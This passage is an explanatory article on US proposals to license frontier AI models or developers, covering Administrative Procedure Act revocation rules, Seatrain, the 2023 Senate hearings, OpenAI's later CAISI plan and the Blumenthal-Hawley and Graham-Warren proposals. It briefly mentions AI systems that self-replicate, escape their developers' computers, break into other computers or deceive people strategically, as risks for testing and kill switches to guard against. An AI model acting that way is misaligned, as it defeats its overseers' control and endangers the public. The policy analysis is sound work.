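# Proposals to license frontier AI models or developers in the United States

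## What a license is, and what it takes to suspend one

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them using very large amounts of computing power and sell access to them. Some developers instead publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. No statute in the United States requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Since May 2023, Senate witnesses, senators of both parties, think tanks and members of the House have proposed requiring federal permission for the models or the companies that develop them. Congress had enacted none of these proposals as of early December 2026.

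Executive policy is still formally voluntary. Under President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers may show the government models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, and section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats compulsory testing before release as a choice for Congress. By October the administration had an unpublished framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) called this framework a "de facto" licensing system. After the midterm elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) pointed out that a statute would have to survive a presidential veto.

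### Four arrangements that people call licensing

A license in the strict sense is government permission without which an activity is unlawful, so the applicant has to wait until an official agrees. Export law has long worked this way. In 2024, for instance, a company needed a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship advanced AI chips to China (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024).

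Registration requires developers to give the government information, but not necessarily to get its approval. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require developers to get government approval for their models. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

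Under a power to prohibit, an activity is lawful unless an official forbids it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the President can block or unwind a deal on its advice. Bullock and colleagues count six blocked deals since 2012. They also write that the committee's review amounts "in effect" to a licensing requirement, so even careful lawyers use the term loosely.

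An emergency order stops something on a finding of urgent danger, whether or not the target holds a license. Under section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, for example, the President may shut down certain devices that emit radio waves once he has proclaimed a war or national emergency.

A license differs from a power to prohibit in what happens when the official does nothing. A developer that needs a license must keep waiting, so an understaffed agency delays every release. If the agency has only a power to prohibit, the developer may go ahead, and a shortage of staff means that releases go ahead unreviewed. Registration can make a power to prohibit more useful, since officials who learn of a model a month before its release have a month to object.

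### The Administrative Procedure Act

Unless Congress provided otherwise, any federal agency that licensed AI models would work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies make rules and decide cases. Section 551(8) of the act, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" more broadly than everyday usage does, to include an agency's permit, certificate, approval or registration, and any "other form of permission".

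A bill's sponsors therefore cannot avoid the Act's licensing rules by choosing the word "registration", at least where a developer must register to operate. A duty only to file reports is a harder case. The phrase "other form of permission" suggests that everything on the list is a kind of permission, and a company that has merely sent in its test results has not received permission. On that reading, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 created no license. A court could rule differently on a borderline scheme.

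The definition of "licensing" in section 551(9) includes granting or refusing a license, suspending it temporarily, ending it through revocation, amending it, and attaching conditions to it. An agency would probably still be licensing if it let a developer keep its license but ordered the developer to switch off one feature of the model.

Under section 551(10), a "sanction" includes revoking or suspending a license, a prohibition, and any "other compulsory or restrictive action", so an agency's order against a company with no license also counts. Section 558(b), in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, allows an agency to impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction that Congress has delegated to it and "as authorized by law". Even if AI models fall within an agency's field, the agency also needs legal authority for the particular action it wants to take.

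Section 558(c) regulates how an agency takes a license away. Before it opens proceedings, the agency must give the license holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify doing so, and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". If an agency believed that a developer was guarding its weights badly, for example, the developer could show that its security already met the standard, or it could fix the security and keep the license.

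The Act excuses an agency from giving this warning and a chance to comply if the conduct was willful or if public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise". An agency that feared a model was helping someone build a biological weapon would presumably rely on the second exception. Neither exception gives the agency the power to suspend a license, which still has to come from another law.

Section 558(c) also does not specify a number of days for the notice or for the proceedings that follow, and it requires only that the agency decide new applications "within a reasonable time". If a bill's sponsors want a model off the market within a day, they have to write that deadline into the bill.

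Section 558(c) requires this warning only for license holders. If a law only lets officials forbid releases, a developer that has lawfully released a model holds no license, so section 558(c) gives it no right to notice. In this respect, a licensing scheme can protect companies more than a law that appears less strict, unless that law has its own notice rules.

### When Congress leaves out a power to revoke

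Some licensing proposals explain in detail how a developer would get a license but never mention how it could lose one. The closest guide to the consequences of that gap is *United States v. Seatrain Lines* (1947), a U.S. Supreme Court case about shipping.

Seatrain's ships carried loaded railroad cars. In 1942 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated carriers, gave the company a certificate to carry "commodities generally" between New York, New Orleans and Texas City. In December 1943 the Commission ruled, in a case about another company, that such wording did not cover freight cars moved by water. A month later it reopened Seatrain's file. It then canceled the certificate and ordered a narrower one in its place, but Seatrain sued and won.

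The Commission had relied on two clauses in its statute. One let it attach "terms, conditions, and limitations" to certificates, and the other let it "suspend, modify, or set aside its orders". Justice Black, writing for the Court, rejected both arguments. The power to attach conditions did not extend to rewriting a certificate after the grant, and an "order" in this statute meant a command about procedure, rates and the like, whereas a certificate marked the end of a proceeding. Congress had expressly allowed the Commission to revoke trucking companies' certificates but had given it no such power over water carriers. The Commission's spokesman had told a Senate committee in 1940 that revocation was not essential for water carriers if the penalties were adequate. Black concluded that once a certificate was final, the Commission could not revoke any part of it "except as specifically authorized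 by Congress".

How far the case would bind an AI agency is open to argument. The Court relied heavily on the contrast between trucks and ships, and a new AI statute might contain nothing comparable. The Court also left open whether an agency may correct a clerical mistake. Still, it stated its conclusion in general terms, and the conclusion fits section 558(b), which the opinion does not cite. If a proposal has no revocation clause, its agency may well be unable to revoke a license it has granted, though it could still impose any fines the statute allowed.

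Agencies can partly get around this by reserving, in the license itself, the power to add conditions later. In *United States v. Rock Island Co* (1951), the Commission had reserved a power in a railroad's certificate to add limits that would keep the railroad's motor service auxiliary to its trains. When the Commission later added such limits, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld them as an exercise of that power and distinguished *Seatrain*. An AI agency might likewise reserve the right to tighten a developer's safety conditions as testing improved. It is much less clear from the ruling whether the agency could reserve a right to cancel the whole license.

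Section 558(c) also makes it harder for an agency to end a license by issuing it for only a year and then declining to renew it. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal properly and on time, the old license does not expire until the agency has finally decided the application. A developer with a doubtful model could keep selling access to it while the agency deliberated.

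### Questions for each proposal

These rules suggest what to look for in a bill or a think tank's plan, whatever its sponsors call it.

- What is unlawful without permission? It could be training a model, releasing it, or being in the business at all. Some drafters use a compute threshold, a line drawn by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, such as 10^26.
- Who grants the permission? The candidates include a new agency and an existing department.
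- On what conditions? A developer might have to pass tests, secure its weights or let outsiders inspect its work.
- Who can withdraw the permission, and on what finding? A broken license condition is usually easier to prove than a danger to the public, and an official who may act only on proof of danger may have to let a violation pass.
- How fast can the official act, and what appeal does the developer have? Much depends on whether the suspension stays in force while a court considers it.
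- Does withdrawal reach a model already released? A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off its customers. With open weights, which anyone may download, the developer cannot recall the copies.

### How far existing powers could stand in for a license

Until Congress passes licensing legislation, a president who wants to control frontier models has to rely on existing statutes. Bullock and colleagues, at the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed those statutes in July 2024. They asked whether the government could use them to track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and to license the models' release. They thought a complete regime would almost certainly need new legislation, and that the executive should not normally create something so large without Congress. They also reviewed the existing powers that might support part of a regime, including some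 that they expected nobody to use.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act is an unlikely source of authority over AI systems. It covers devices that emit radio waves within a certain range of frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Many computers arguably fit that description, but a data center that moves its data through optical fiber may not. According to the memo, no president has ever used the section, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to AI systems.

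The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In settling such suits, companies have promised better data security, and some had to delete models built from illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues imagined similar settlements with AI developers, which would amount to something like licensing one company at a time. They doubted that the Commission wanted to take this on, and consumer protection law is an awkward fit for weapons risks.

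The government could also use its position as a customer and refuse contracts to any developer that released a powerful model without a safety review. According to the memo, courts would probably uphold such a condition. A company could avoid it by giving up federal money. To make that harder, the government might also forbid its contractors to deal with developers that ignored the rules, a step the memo calls novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

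The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defense, was the legal basis for the reporting duty in Biden's order. The Act also appears to let the President allocate scarce materials, so in theory he could reserve AI chips for companies that met safety requirements. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and this use of it seemed unlikely. Another provision shields companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements with the President's approval. Developers could use it to agree on common safety standards or a pause, though no company would have to join.

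The International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches further, but only where a foreign country or national is involved. The President might use it to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The statute exempts "informational materials", and in 2024 it was unclear whether these included model weights.

Export controls come closest to a real license. The control list had more than 3,000 entries in 2024 and can include software, and "export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public comment. Nvidia received one on August 26, 2022, about chips bound for China and Russia. The rules generally exempt software that its maker has published without restriction,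 which avoids most First Amendment problems but leaves open weights largely uncontrolled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for the letter plausible, but objections to it appeared on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

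## The Senate testimony of 2023: calls for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, asked the Senate to license AI development three years before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. He testified on May 16, 2023, before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and its GPT-4 model in March. The other two witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI methods, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

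### Altman's agency

According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said in his opening statement that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, raised the idea of revoking licenses. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. He wanted an AI agency that "issues them a license and can take it away", since a company that could lose its business would have a reason to behave. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

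Later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific rules. Altman began with Graham's idea of a new agency, which would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the license, and would ensure that developers complied with safety standards. Those standards would include tests that a model had to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Altman also wanted independent experts to audit the results.

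He did not specify what would require a license. "Development and release" would cover training a model as well as selling it, "any effort" suggests a whole research program, and a test before deployment concerns one model. The consequences of revoking a license would depend on whether it covered a company or a single model. If the company holds the license, as Graham's remark about going out of business implied, a developer could lose the right to run all its models because of one, and an agency might hesitate to impose so heavy a penalty. Licensing each model separately would let the agency stop a dangerous one without affecting the others.

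Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest line to draw would be the amount of computing power used in training, though the number would have to change, and would fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents.

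The first example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, earlier in the hearing. He had said that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work), not for what models could do at the time. But Marcus had already cited research in which chatbots changed their users' opinions. Read literally, a threshold of influencing beliefs would have covered models already on sale.

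Altman also said little about when a developer would lose its license. He mentioned withdrawal together with safety standards, so a developer that failed the tests or broke the standards would presumably risk losing it. He did not say what the agency would have to prove, how quickly it could act, whether the developer could appeal, or what would happen to a model already in use.

In his written answers of June 22, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and pointed to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He wrote that license holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He left open how to define the models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms, and he did not mention revocation. A bill drafted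 from those answers alone would have raised the *Seatrain* problem, because the agency could have granted licenses but quite possibly could not have canceled them.

The same answers show how difficult the tests would have been to write. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, but Altman described a process. OpenAI sent models to a safety board only if their capabilities were significantly greater and more novel than those of existing models. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, and at other times it asked whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. An agency could revoke a license because a model missed a numerical target, but it would have far more trouble defending a revocation on the ground that a company's understanding had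 not converged.

### Marcus on review and recall

Marcus took drug regulation as his model. Before a company introduced a system to something like 100 million people, it would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would review the case before the company got its license. He would let companies release products to a million or even 10 million people first, so that problems could surface on a smaller scale. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added that small research deployments should need little more than "simple registration", while examiners of large ones could ask for more data and further safeguards.

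His threshold therefore depended on the number of users, while Altman's depended on the power of the model. The number of users is a sensible measure of potential harm for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a poor one for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. A developer also can't be sure at launch how many people will use a model.

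Another difficulty is deciding who would need the license, as one of Marcus's own examples shows. A few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, someone else built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let AI systems use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said that an outside agency should get assurances about cybersecurity before the release of such a product. But OpenAI had made the plugins, not Auto-GPT, and the program's author could hardly have known that it would attract a large audience.

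Marcus's second proposal to Kennedy was a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow products after release, "with authority to call things back". A recall differs from revoking a license because it need not affect the company's right to offer other products. Marcus came closest to naming a trigger for a recall when he discussed Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had recommended that the journalist Kevin Roose get a divorce. Two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had come off the market after problems. Marcus said he would have withdrawn Sydney temporarily, and that Microsoft's failure to do so had pushed him from technical writing into policy work.

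Marcus's Sydney example suggests he would have allowed a recall for erratic behavior in public, even if it fell well short of an urgent danger, but he never turned the example into a rule. His written answers asked only for an agency empowered "to act quickly as new risks become realized", without specifying a required finding or a deadline.

In those answers, Marcus also recommended licensing and watermarking all deployed generative AI systems so that investigators could trace harms and liability. This kind of license would cover systems of any size and identify their makers. It would not by itself require anyone to judge a system safe, so it has more in common with registration than with his FDA-style review.

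### Montgomery on regulating uses

IBM wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach Montgomery called "precision regulation". The government would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and for riskier uses they would assess the effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would ban some uses.

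Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology. Montgomery replied, "I don't think so", arguing that existing regulators could act in their own fields. When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce such tools, she said "some of them, potentially, yes", but did not get to say which. Her proposal otherwise did not include licensing. If a bank used an AI tool to discriminate in granting credit, the bank would be liable under existing law, as it would if an employee had made the decision.

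Hirono thought the approach too narrow, since the same tool can write a funny joke or help with election fraud. This is a serious problem in regulating general-purpose models. A banking regulator may be able to stop a bank from using such a model, but it has no obvious way to deal with a model used in every industry, or with a danger that isn't specific to any industry. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Later, when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency as well, Montgomery answered "absolutely", so IBM's opposition was softer than its exchange with Graham suggests.

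### Microsoft's blueprint and the later hearings

On May 25, nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, in which it was more specific than Altman had been about what to license. It proposed licenses both for highly capable foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, and for the data centers that host them. A developer would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, test the model with outside experts, and deploy it only in a licensed data center. The regulator could therefore act against the data center as well as the developer. Microsoft wrote far more about a license holder's duties than about how it might lose the license.

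Microsoft separately proposed requiring "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, so that operators could slow the systems or switch them off. This was an engineering requirement that would not have applied to chatbots, and operators would have been able to use the brakes without an official withdrawing a license.

The subcommittee held another hearing on July 25, which Tech Policy Press transcribed in *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, recommended licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. He also wanted regulators to restrict systems that posed unacceptable risks. Such a restriction could apply to a licensed developer's model, so Bengio was in effect asking for a power to prohibit systems as well as a licensing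 requirement.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said new models should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release, with some of the tests run by outside parties and government national security experts. He did not build his proposal around a license, but a model that failed the tests could not be sold, so the requirement would work much like a license at the point of release. On recalling models, he said that a company loses control of a model once it releases the weights.

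The most concrete triggers came from Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. Stuart Russell, who had worked in AI research for more than 40 years, called for a kill switch that would have to operate if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. He also wanted mandatory recall of systems that broke the rules, for offenses ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. Such a list is appealing because officials would only have to establish what a system did, not how dangerous it might become. But the defamation example makes the list so strict that few chatbots of 2023 would have stayed on the market if Congress had enforced Russell's rule to the letter. In May, Marcus had told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment.

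By the hearing of September 12, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their own framework, centered on licensing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed it and supported licenses for both advanced models and high-risk uses, overseen by an independent agency. His position combined Altman's focus on models with Montgomery's focus on uses. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was more doubtful that one country could contain the technology, because models are portable and developers elsewhere can build them. The third witness, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, supported bans on particular uses and legal duties of loyalty to users (*Testimony of Woodrow Hartzog*, 2023). He saw as much danger in what companies do with ordinary systems as in the arrival of very powerful ones.

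### Who benefits from a license

The first objections appeared within days of Altman's testimony. AIwire (2023) reported disdain from some people and applause from some AI experts. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written the same week, said the licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, warned in 2023 that licensing could hurt competition and innovation.

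One worry is that licensing may protect companies that already have licenses from new rivals. Preparing an application, paying for tests and waiting for an answer cost roughly the same regardless of the applicant's size, so they burden small companies more. The other worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

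Both worries came up at the hearing. Marcus himself warned of rules that do little except keep out "the little players". Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, said that companies' scientists would outmaneuver any agency without money and expertise of its own. Hawley went further, arguing that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate and that Congress should instead let people harmed by AI sue its makers in federal court. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is itself a powerful tool. He had a point about ordinary injuries, but a damages claim cannot take a dangerous model out of use within a day.

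Altman responded to concerns about competition by proposing to exempt small developers. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. This addresses the concern for developers who stay small, but a startup that wants to compete with the leaders will eventually cross the threshold. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology on a later OpenAI plan, describes testing and audit requirements as a "tollbooth" at that point. The burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests. Altman told Booker that few companies could afford to train frontier models anyway. License fees might be minor compared with the cost of training, and a long wait for approval could hurt a challenger more than the fees.

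To guard against regulatory capture, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people from the frontier companies, which makes some movement between regulator and industry almost unavoidable, so she recommends recusals, firewalls and cooling-off periods. But an honest official with no financial interest may still have to rely on tests that the companies helped to design. She thinks the choice of measurements gives industry more lasting influence than the wording of the statute does.

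Concentration would also make a license harder to withdraw. If only a handful of companies held licenses, suspending even one could cut off a large share of the country's users and businesses. The agency would have a strong practical reason to accept promises of improvement instead, even without regulatory capture.

### How OpenAI changed its position

When Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He had raised the same concern in 2023, when Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of an agency. The first peril Altman named was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead. He treated this then as a risk to manage while building a licensing system, but by 2025 it had become his reason for rejecting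 prior approval.

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI set out a replacement for its licensing proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law centered on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments".

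The developer would therefore make the final decision, even after a bad result. It would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan would require developers to wait for a test but not to pass it. A developer that released a model before the evaluation was over, and before the deadline, would presumably break the law, so for that period the plan resembles a license. After the deadline, nothing in the plan would prevent release. The government would have granted no permission that it could later suspend, and OpenAI did not propose an emergency power to take a released model out of use. Altman's plan of May 2023, by contrast, would have required a model to pass specific tests before deployment.

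OpenAI did propose that large frontier developers undergo a yearly independent audit, report critical safety incidents, and face "enforceable consequences," which it did not specify, if they neglected their duties. They would remain liable for severe harms. Federal agencies would use a frontier system only after it had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

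Khan calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks publicity and liability may be enough for most purposes but are weak against catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit afterward does not undo the event. She also worries that the deadline binds the developer least when CAISI has the most work, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. She acknowledges the case for OpenAI's design, which avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its release. OpenAI similarly wanted several sources of expertise instead of one "institutional gatekeeper", and evaluations that would not discourage companies from releasing improvements step by step.

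Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic moved in a different direction, publishing a plan based on aviation regulation. According to Khan's summary, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. This goes further than Amodei's July 2023 testimony, which focused on testing before release.

OpenAI also can't justify its change of position by saying that the models Altman had in mind in 2023 were still far off. He had proposed licensing only for future, much more powerful systems. By September 2026, OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The Trump administration had reviewed Astra under its voluntary framework, and Altman called the review a "productive process". He also said he had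 expected Congress to establish a basic framework after his first testimony, and he attributed its failure to do so to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation.

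## The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the 2025 bill that followed it

On September 8, 2023, four months after leading the hearing at which Altman testified, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline of the law they wanted. Blumenthal called it a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" and hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The senators did not introduce their bill on testing the most powerful models until September 2025, and it required testing instead of a license.

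### The licensing paragraph

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework as a single page. Its licensing proposal is one paragraph long, and the rest covers liability, export controls, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small firm that sold face-matching software to police would need a license, as OpenAI would. To get one, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's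 economic effects.

All four conditions concern how a developer runs its business. None requires a model to achieve a particular result, as the tests Altman proposed would have. Under the framework, a developer could run an excellent testing program, find that its model helped people make weapons, and still meet the testing condition. The oversight body might reasonably object that a company willing to release such a model has no real risk management program, but it would then have to show that the company's management was inadequate, which is harder than pointing to a failed test.

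### What the framework leaves open

The framework does not specify what would be unlawful without a license. The senators wrote that companies "should be required to register", but not whether a company could train or release a model while its application was pending, or what the penalty would be for never applying. The word "developing" suggests that the license comes before training, but the condition about testing before deployment fits better with a license that comes before release, since a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. The use of "register" rather than "apply" matters less, since a registration can be a license under the Administrative Procedure Act.

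The framework also sets no threshold for what counts as a sophisticated model. It gives GPT-4 as an example but specifies no minimum computing power, capabilities or number of users. GPT-4 was among the most capable models in September 2023. If a bill had used it as a permanent yardstick, the license would within a few years have covered models behind the frontier.

The framework does not mention suspension or revocation. Its consumer section uses the phrase "safety brakes" to mean telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. The phrase could be mistaken for a power to stop a model, because Microsoft's blueprint had used it for shutdown controls.

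The senators arguably implied a power to revoke the license. They wanted it to be "conditioned on" developers "maintaining" the four programs, so a developer that shut down its testing program would no longer meet the condition. The condition would have little force if the developer could keep the license anyway. The framework also refers to "oversight body enforcement", and the senators had led the hearing at which Graham and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to take a license away.

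If Congress enacted the framework's wording, a court would probably want more than that to find a power to revoke licenses. In *Seatrain*, an express power to attach conditions did not include a power to revoke. The word "enforcement" gives limited support because the senators used it in their paragraph on liability, which would hold companies responsible for models that breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm. Fines and damages would satisfy that wording. A developer that quietly dropped its testing program but had not yet harmed anyone might not be covered at all. Read literally, the power to audit also covers only companies "seeking licenses", not those that already have one.

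Blumenthal and Hawley probably intended the license to be revocable, and a one-page outline can leave that detail for later. A court might also distinguish *Seatrain*, but a bill's drafters would have been unwise to rely on that. They would also have needed to decide who could revoke a license, on what finding and how quickly. The framework does not address those points.

### What two think tanks wanted a bill to specify

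Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was open to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to license AI software. In its response to the framework, CSET argued that Congress first had to define safety, responsibility and harm, so that companies would know what they had to mitigate before release. As a starting point, it offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems have caused harm.

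Incident records would help a regulator write rules about familiar problems such as faulty facial recognition. They would be much less useful for deciding whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, because the regulator would want to refuse or withdraw the license before the first such incident.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was more enthusiastic. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), it urged Congress to turn the framework into law. It interpreted the licensing paragraph as a strict requirement that companies "apply for and receive a license". It wanted the bill to include specific criteria for which systems needed a license, and the oversight body to adjust the thresholds over time as better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

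The group also said that, before granting a license, the body should examine how well the developer's technical safeguards worked and what their limits were. It should find out which parts of the model the developer planned to share, with whom, and how it would keep everyone else out. It should also get the developer's own analysis of whether the model could write malware, design biological weapons, replicate itself or deceive people strategically. Examining these things is clearly better than asking whether a company has a testing program, because an agency could refuse a license based on what it found.

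The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those used for demand forecasting, fraud detection and autonomous transportation. This would have narrowed the framework considerably. The senators might well have counted the last two as high-risk uses, since a fraud detector can wrongly freeze someone's bank account and a self-driving system can kill people. The center was concerned mainly with catastrophes, which it thought runaway AI progress could cause within three to 10 years.

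Neither group addressed how a developer would lose its license. The Center for AI Policy relied on liability to discipline companies after release, and proposed that developers pay for damage above $100 million even without proof of negligence. This would give a company a strong reason to withdraw a dangerous model, but no official could order it to.

### The revocation clause in the Graham-Warren bill

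Graham had already put a revocable license into a bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, which he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 27, 2023. The bill would create a five-member commission, with no more than three members from the same party and an office to license the operators of "dominant platforms". In a summary, Graham's office gave Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of companies the commission would police.

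A platform owned by a publicly traded company needs at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States. Either the owner must also have US sales or a market value above $550 billion, or the platform must have a billion users worldwide. These thresholds are lower for private companies. The owner must also be able to cut other businesses off from their customers or from a tool they need.

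The bill's definition of a platform includes digital assistants, so a popular chatbot could qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* noted that the rules on content moderation might require a chatbot's operator to tell users when it had blocked a prompt. But the license would cover neither training nor the release of a model by a company without a dominant platform. Like Marcus's threshold, it would not cover a dangerous model with few users. The license's duties concern content moderation, competition, privacy and foreign ownership, and do not include a safety test for AI models.

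The bill is far more detailed than the framework about withdrawing a license. Section 2603 sets out the procedure:

1. The licensing office files a petition with the commission.
2. The operator has up to 180 days to explain why revocation is not justified.
3. The commission rules within 180 days of receiving the operator's response, or within 180 days of the deadline if there is no response.
4. If the commission decides to revoke, the operator has 90 days to go to court.
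5. The license ends one year after the commission's decision, or one year after the commission determines that the court will not overturn it, whichever is later.

If both sides use all their time and nobody sues, the operator loses the license almost two years after the petition. Even if the operator answers and the commission rules on the day of the petition, the operator keeps the license for another year. The bill gives no one the power to suspend the license in the meantime.

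The commission must consider whether the operator has engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm to users, employees, business partners, communities or others, and whether it has failed to deal with the causes, for example by dismissing the executives in charge. The commission has to weigh these factors but does not have to make findings on them, though it would struggle to defend a revocation without such findings. The clause on misconduct is subject to a "paragraph (4)" that does not exist in that subsection, so the drafters may have removed a limit or forgotten to write one.

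Revocation would end the company's status as a corporation under federal law and bar it from operating in the United States. The government almost certainly would not do this to Google over one bad model. The long delays before revocation make sense for such a severe penalty, but they would make it useless against a model that had just turned out to be dangerous.

The bill's faster powers do not depend on the license. After notice and a hearing, the commission could order a company to stop a practice that broke the law, and the order would stay in force during an appeal unless the commission or the court decided otherwise. The commission could also ask a federal court for a temporary injunction, or for fines of up to 15 percent of the parent company's annual revenue. For AI, the main obstacle would be showing a violation, since the bill has no rule against releasing a dangerous model. An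 AI advisory board would recommend rules to the commission, and those rules might fill part of that gap.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

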